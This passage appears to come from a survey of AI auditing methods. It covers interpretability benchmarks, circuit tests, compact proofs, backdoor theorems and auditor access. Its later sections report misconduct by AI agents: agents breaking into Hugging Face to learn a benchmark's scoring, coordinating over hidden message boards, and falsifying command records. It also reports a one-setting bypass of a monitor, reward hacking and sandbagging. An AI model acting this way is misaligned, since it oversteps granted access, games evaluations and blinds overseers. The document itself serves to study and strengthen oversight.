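Suppose the queries and the explanation leave the auditor with even odds on whether the lender will approve an applicant, and the tool shifts the odds to 60–40 one way or the other. The mutual information is

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.0201

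and the limit is √(0.0201 / 2) ≈ 0.1003, or about 10 points. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, almost exactly the limit. If the explanation already gives away the answer, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. The limit applies only to predicting answers. A white-box tool could still distinguish the two lenders whose models give identical answers for different reasons.

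Pando, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, controls for this problem by varying how well its models explain their decisions. Each of the 720 small models makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten fields. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest learned to give only the decision.

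The auditor saw ten random inputs with the audited model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 used these to guess the rule, and another language model applied the guess to the remaining 90 inputs. To get an explanation, the researchers started the audited model's reply with its decision and "because". The table shows the percentage of decisions the auditor predicted correctly.

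| What the auditor had besides the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

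A truthful explanation was more useful than any white-box tool, but a false one left the auditor slightly worse off than having the examples alone. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to the decision, helped in all three cases. Gradients also helped, but no other internal tool helped reliably.

Relevance patching was better at identifying the right fields than at predicting decisions. Where the models had learned no explanation, it scored 78.4 out of 100 for naming the right fields and no others, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. But a rule with four fields contains 15 separate tests, and the auditor also has to find the cut-off points, such as how many horsepower a car needs. With rules this complex, every method predicted only about 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

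These results probably overstate how much white-box access would help an auditor who can choose queries. Pando's inputs were random, so the auditor couldn't change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. The advantage of relevance patching also shrank with more examples. It was about 10 points with three examples when the explanation was missing or false.

Knowing the form of the rule also helped. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, generated trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. The program used no language model or internal information. It correctly predicted 78.5% of decisions on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, and 77.1% on the models with no trained explanation.

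The researchers also had an AI agent search for a better white-box method. It tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, combining relevance patching with other techniques, but improved accuracy by only one or two points.

### Does the way of planting matter?

A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless behaviours: making false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each in small models with about a billion weights, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, because more frequent behaviour may be easier to detect.

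How easily white-box tools could find a behaviour still varied greatly with the training method. No method consistently made behaviours easiest to find across all the behaviours, tools and types of model. But the most realistic method, which added the behaviour to the data for a normal stage of training, often made it harder to find than separate fine-tuning did. The behaviour was usually much harder to find when a second model learned it from the first model's answers. White-box results on ordinary planted behaviours may therefore be too optimistic.

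Planting a hidden behaviour can also make white-box tools look worse by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of Pando's models with a method that compares better and worse answers. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation and often gave no reason for their decisions. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that recovered more general knowledge and conversational ability. This damage may explain part of the logit lens's poor result in Pando, although the evidence is only a correlation.

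Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent examined 163 models with and without white-box tools. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but on the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

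When it could only ask questions, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The researchers had trained the models only to choose the biased answer, not to explain or hide it. So the benefit of white-box access in this experiment depended partly on which bias the researchers had planted.

The models in all these games are much smaller than the most capable ones, and the auditors were often weak. Cywiński and colleagues used auditors smaller than the secret-keeping models to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent could write its own varied prompts, but it could also make better use of sparse autoencoder features, so the comparison might shift in either direction.

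Researchers can't easily play an auditing game with a behaviour that emerged naturally, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. The paper measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions of a model's behaviour. Researchers can check these predictions by running the model, without planting anything in it.

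## When does an account of a model's internals count as proof?

Looking inside a model usually gives an auditor an account of how it works, such as "unit h makes the model reject night-time applications from one postcode". Whether this account supports a claim about the model's behaviour depends on three properties. The account is faithful if intervening on the parts it names changes the output as it predicts. It is complete if it explains nearly all of the behaviour, and general if it also holds on inputs the auditor didn't use to find it.

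Most of the tests for these properties concern circuits. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly carry out a task together.

### Faithfulness

An auditor can remove the named part and see what happens. Forcing h to 0 should raise an affected applicant's log-odds by 100 and leave everyone else's unchanged. The auditor can also do the reverse, keeping the circuit and fixing the output of every other component at some reference value. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes removing the circuit as a test of whether it is necessary, and keeping only the circuit as a test of whether it is sufficient. In simplified form, the score for sufficiency is

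faithfulness = m(circuit alone) / m(whole model)

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. A perfect circuit scores 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which looked for circuits that handle ambiguous sentences, reports scores of 0.07 and 0.23 in one model. A circuit in a smaller model scored 3.48, so its preference was about three and a half times as strong as the whole model's. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features even in the smaller model.

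The result also depends on the reference value. Suppose an auditor claims that the lender's formula is sufficient without the hidden rule, and tests this by holding h at its average. The average over all applications is 0.0001, which lowers the log-odds by only 0.01, so the claim appears correct. But if the auditor uses the average over night-time applications from the postcode, which is 1, the network refuses almost everyone.

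*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a real model. The circuit included 67 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The whole model gave the right answer a log-probability margin of 1.13. When the researchers fixed the other heads' outputs at their averages on natural text, the margin fell to about −0.8, as if the circuit did nothing useful.

### Completeness

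A circuit can reproduce the model's answers and still omit something important. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits may reach the same faithfulness score, but a circuit that is also complete should be nearly unique.

Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a test for completeness in 2022, which *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) writes as

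|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is any part of the circuit and F measures performance. If the circuit is complete, removing K should affect the circuit and the model in the same way.

Suppose the lender's network has two copies of h, but the auditor's account includes only one, along with the formula. Let F be 1 if a well-paid applicant who triggers the rule gets the loan, and 0 otherwise. With nothing removed, F is 0 for both the circuit and the model, so the difference is 0. If the auditor removes the known copy from both, F becomes 1 for the circuit but stays 0 for the model, because the second copy still blocks the loan. The difference is then 1, so the auditor knows that the account is missing something.

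A circuit with 20 components has more than a million possible subsets K, so researchers can test only some of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead removes the whole circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does the task. The remainder needn't score zero. In *Query Circuits*, both the remainder and randomly assembled circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so the auditor needs a random circuit for comparison.

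### Generality

An account can hold for one sentence and fail for a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of openly available models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, using the Jaccard index:

J = (features on both lists) / (features on either list)

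If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, J = 10/30, or about 0.33. Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average J across layers of 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the tool. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. At the low end, only about 5 of the 20 features stayed the same. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, which could mislead an auditor who relied on them to spot dangerous requests.

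The features may have changed because the model itself was processing the sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. They also used formal verification to calculate a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder's output could be from the activations it was meant to reproduce, for any input in a region around a sentence. Retraining the autoencoder cut this limit by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay on the list. The verification software can't yet handle a full model, so they had to check each layer separately.

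### How many interventions are enough?

An account that holds on a sample of prompts may fail on others, just as a model tested on a sample of inputs may. The risk is greater if the auditor tries many circuits and keeps the best, because one of them may do well on the sample by luck.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for claims that some set of at most k attention heads is enough for a task. In one task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used activation patching to replace the chosen heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer.

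Researchers often try every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set's success rate exceeds a threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time even with 2,000.

The alternative that He and colleagues propose keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, and limits the probability of accepting a false claim to α. Any such method needs, on average, at least

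ln(1/α) / D

interventions, where D is the average evidence from each one. For a single set of heads with success rate p and a threshold τ,

D = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

Suppose the threshold is 90% and α is 5%. If the heads succeed 95% of the time, D is about 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 interventions. If they succeed 91% of the time, the minimum rises to about 5,200. In most trials, the method needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

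The researchers then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, recording in advance each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set of heads was enough took many more, because they had to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

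An account of one model may not apply to another in the same family. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads sufficient for this task had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights, but three in both the smaller and the larger model.

These guarantees apply only to prompts like the ones tested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and proves that a circuit agrees with the model on every input in a continuous region, but its experiments are on image models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same when the data changes slightly, but warns that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

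### Can an explanation predict an experiment?

An auditor can also judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the input changes. Pando used this test with planted rules, and *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, used it with behaviours that nobody had planted.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. If so, changing them to "a" and "b" should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

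The researchers automated this procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviours in real chatbot conversations and ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers each time. For each behaviour, the researchers converted up to four of the results into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points, and false only if it was at most 15.

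Another language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It received the conversation and the proposed edit, and in some runs it was also allowed up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUROC over 1,294 claims, which measures how well the estimates separated true claims from false ones.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
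|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools often detected both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

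A plausible description could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user hadn't said which channel they meant, and Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The tools had done better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. The researchers suggest this is because planting often leaves unusual content in the activations, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt.

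The study tests explanations of behaviour, so its result doesn't show that the tools describe activations wrongly. An accurate account of the internals may still not help explain behaviour. The study also excluded activation patching and steering, because an auditor who can intervene comes close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. For behaviours like these, anyone who can query the model can run the experiment. The tools would be most useful for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, but researchers can't check the answers to those questions.

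### Compact proofs

All the tests so far use samples of some kind. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses accounts of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

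The researchers first worked out how the model does this. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that received the most. They turned this account into a program that calculates a figure b from the weights, and proved that for any weights at all,

b ≤ true accuracy

Running the program on a model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. Where the account doesn't explain part of the model, the program calculates the minimum as if that part reduced accuracy as much as possible.

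The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works but a lot of computation. A shorter proof uses a property of these transformers to check far fewer cases. For example, to prove that the model is right about (5, 9, 20, 7), it is enough to check certain sequences made up of 5, 7 and 20, or of 7, 9 and 20. A still shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. The table gives averages for 151 trained models.

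| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and gives up less than 5 points of accuracy.

A better account of the lender's network lets an auditor prove more about how often it agrees with the formula. If the auditor has shown that h is active only for night-time applications from one postcode, which make up 1 in 10,000 applications, they can prove at least 99.99% agreement without running the network on any of them. An auditor who knows only that h lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of −100 must assume that h could make the network refuse anybody, and so can guarantee agreement only on applicants whom the formula would refuse anyway.

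Gross and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. When the shortest proof in their table used the fact that some parts of the model hardly vary, its guarantee rose from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation. Proofs that treated attention as a single simple pattern also gave better guarantees for models whose attention was closer to that pattern.

A compact proof can expose a weak explanation that other tests have missed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues couldn't turn either explanation into a useful guarantee of accuracy that was quicker to calculate than trying every input. They found structure that both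 papers had overlooked and based a new explanation on it. For 45% of their networks, the new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

Wu and colleagues require the program to give a valid minimum whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. But a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, since someone might find a better way to turn the same explanation into a proof.

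### Why the method hasn't scaled

The main obstacle to proof is that any simplified account contains small errors, which can add up. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps and each may be off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are random, the total will typically be off by about 7, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for 50. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's weight tables separately, the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. Large models have many more steps in which errors could build up.

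Their transformers also had only one layer and lacked some components of ordinary language models. A proof needs an exact definition of the right answer as well, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but not when it is to write a helpful or honest reply.

A model with a guaranteed average accuracy can also fail in rare cases. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows mistakes on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an auditor can't tell from the guarantee which ones. They could easily include the inputs affected by a rule like the lender's.

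Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. It estimates the average output from the weights alone and does better than sampling. But the networks are untrained, and an estimate doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

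### Limits in principle

A program's code can reveal more than any practical number of queries, even if nobody understands the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012) that for some programs this remains true no matter how thoroughly someone scrambles the code.

Their argument uses two programs. The first returns a secret number if it receives the right password, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password and reports whether it returned the secret number. With a long enough password, an auditor who can only send queries has almost no chance of distinguishing the first program from one that always returns 0. An auditor who has the code, even in scrambled form, can distinguish them by giving it to the second program. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled program must still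 return the same outputs. The researchers also combined the two programs into one with the same property.

The theorem applies to purpose-built programs and doesn't show that an auditor can learn what they want to know from an ordinary model's weights. The auditor in the example learns that the program hides something but may not learn the password.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can in some cases hide behaviour in it that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof for auditors with full access covers only two simple kinds of model, those using random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It doesn't cover deep networks or the transformers behind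 language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for other common training methods.

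## What access do auditors get, and what do records and training data add?

An auditor with the lender's weights can find the hidden postcode rule but can't tell how it got there. An employee may have asked for it, or the model may have learned it from training data that included a month when a faulty program refused every night-time application from that postcode. Both histories could produce the same weights. The difference matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the lender meant to exclude people, and to anyone trying to fix the model, since retraining it on the same data could bring the rule back. To settle the question, the auditor needs outside-the-box evidence, such as training data, logs, internal documents and interviews with staff.

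### What records can settle

A model's test score is hard to interpret if the questions were in its training data. Suppose a language model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. An auditor searches the training data and finds 300 of the questions there. The model got 92% of those right, but only 62% of the other 200. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model will do on new questions, unless those 200 were harder. A text search can also miss reworded or translated questions.

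Without the training data, an auditor can only look for hints of what it contains, for example by checking whether the model can complete a question word for word from its first half. Outsiders may not know which datasets to search. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies AI models, lists OpenAI's five largest public data sources as "Not disclosed".

Training records also show what the developer rewarded. Many language models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from developers' own reports. In one, because of a technical error, Anthropic based part of the reward on the model's private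 reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that scored well instead of reasoning that showed what it was doing. An auditor who didn't know about the error might trust that reasoning too much.

Apollo Research has warned that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then vanish because the model stops writing out its plans or learns to word them innocently. An auditor who tests checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, could see signs that might be missing from the final model and look up what the model was learning when they appeared.

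Many safeguards are separate from the model, so its weights contain no information about them. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A bug also caused the software to miss any agents that other agents had started.

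A developer's own figures may leave out the activity that matters most. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness.

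The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

The records suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Someone who saw only the attack might assume that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

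Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but after they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could show what the attackers did, but not how many agents saw the plan and stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them from the first set, from agents that had used the message board for any purpose. METR then found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

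METR also tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered only a little over 90% of the activity.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people couldn't have read all this material, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A transcript of 5 million tokens is roughly 3.75 million words, which would take about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

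The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It missed a large amount of the data for one draft chart, and elsewhere reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one of them used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

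AI analysis detects some kinds of misbehaviour more reliably than others. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on transcripts that people had already checked for misbehaviour. The strongest models caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging, while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless transcripts.

Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A model with those error rates would flag 800 of them and 4,950 of the other 99,000, so about 14% of its flags would be right. An auditor who knows the error rates can still estimate how common sandbagging is by correcting for the false alarms, as in the earlier example of a probe.

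Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how often misbehaviour occurs, but not yet suitable when an audit needs to catch nearly every case. Most of their sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so the detection rate may differ for models that sabotage tasks unprompted.

### What the investigators could not establish

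The agents had tampered with some of the evidence by falsifying records of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was an obvious small test, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace.

The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They could read what it had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances.

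The agreed scope also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they took orders from each other. The training records might have confirmed this, but METR had no mandate to look into it.

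OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

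### What auditors usually get

Even with these limits, the investigators saw far more than most outside evaluators of leading models, who work remotely. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, METR (2026) queried the final model and a version without its usual guardrails through an interface. OpenAI also provided the model's full written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

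For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. The access included models the public couldn't use, but METR still relied largely on the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

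### What the law requires

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider is obeying the law when the documents it has requested aren't enough to tell. The Commission can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but other auditors can't use this power.

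Charnock and colleagues quote the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies that sign must have suitably qualified outsiders, independent of the company, evaluate their models.

They also quote two American state laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most capable models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the law. That section also requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A compliance audit may involve checking documents and procedures more than testing a model. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary gives the state the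 developer's conclusions but may not contain enough evidence to check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to give outsiders more access than these laws require. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators in their offices. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

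Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding, access and reporting, and is discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

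On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on press reports and on the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
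| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the two sides haven't yet agreed the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
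| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

This is much more outside-the-box evidence than remote evaluators usually get, and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the evidence will help assessors find failures the company hadn't anticipated. Critics replied that assessors don't have the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that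 in many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of the assessors' teams.

Restrictions on interviews could matter as much as restrictions on data. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor without any, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also warned that auditors who share an office and social life with the staff may find it harder to criticise them.

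OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

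### GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, had set out terms for such arrangements in September. They recommend that evaluators examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request.

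They would also stay permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants and the largest banks. Internal systems change so often that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. If a company or evaluator can't yet support permanent auditors, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews that last as long as the work requires, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce, by contrast, run for fixed periods.

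The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether anything removed was important to their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the system matured, to a government agency. The company would also publish how it planned to act on the recommendations. None of this would bind a company that declined to take part, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could expose cooperative companies to legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

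### Deep access without releasing the weights

An auditor with de facto white-box access could run a program on the lender's servers that forces h to 0, reruns 1,000 applications and returns only the number of approvals. The provider has to limit how much such a program can return, because it could otherwise print the model's weights. With a limit of one megabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take over 2,700 years. The limit wouldn't protect the lender's formula, because its three numbers take up far less than a megabyte.

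The limit would also restrict the auditor. If a model has 8,192 activations per token at some layer and stores each in two bytes, a megabyte holds that layer's activations for only about 60 tokens. The auditor would have to do nearly all the analysis on the provider's servers, where the provider could study the auditor's methods and prepare for the next audit. The auditor would also have to trust the provider to run the code on the right model, unless a cryptographic proof could confirm it. Remote access creates another risk for the provider, because someone who stole the auditor's login details might be able to copy the weights or insert a backdoor.

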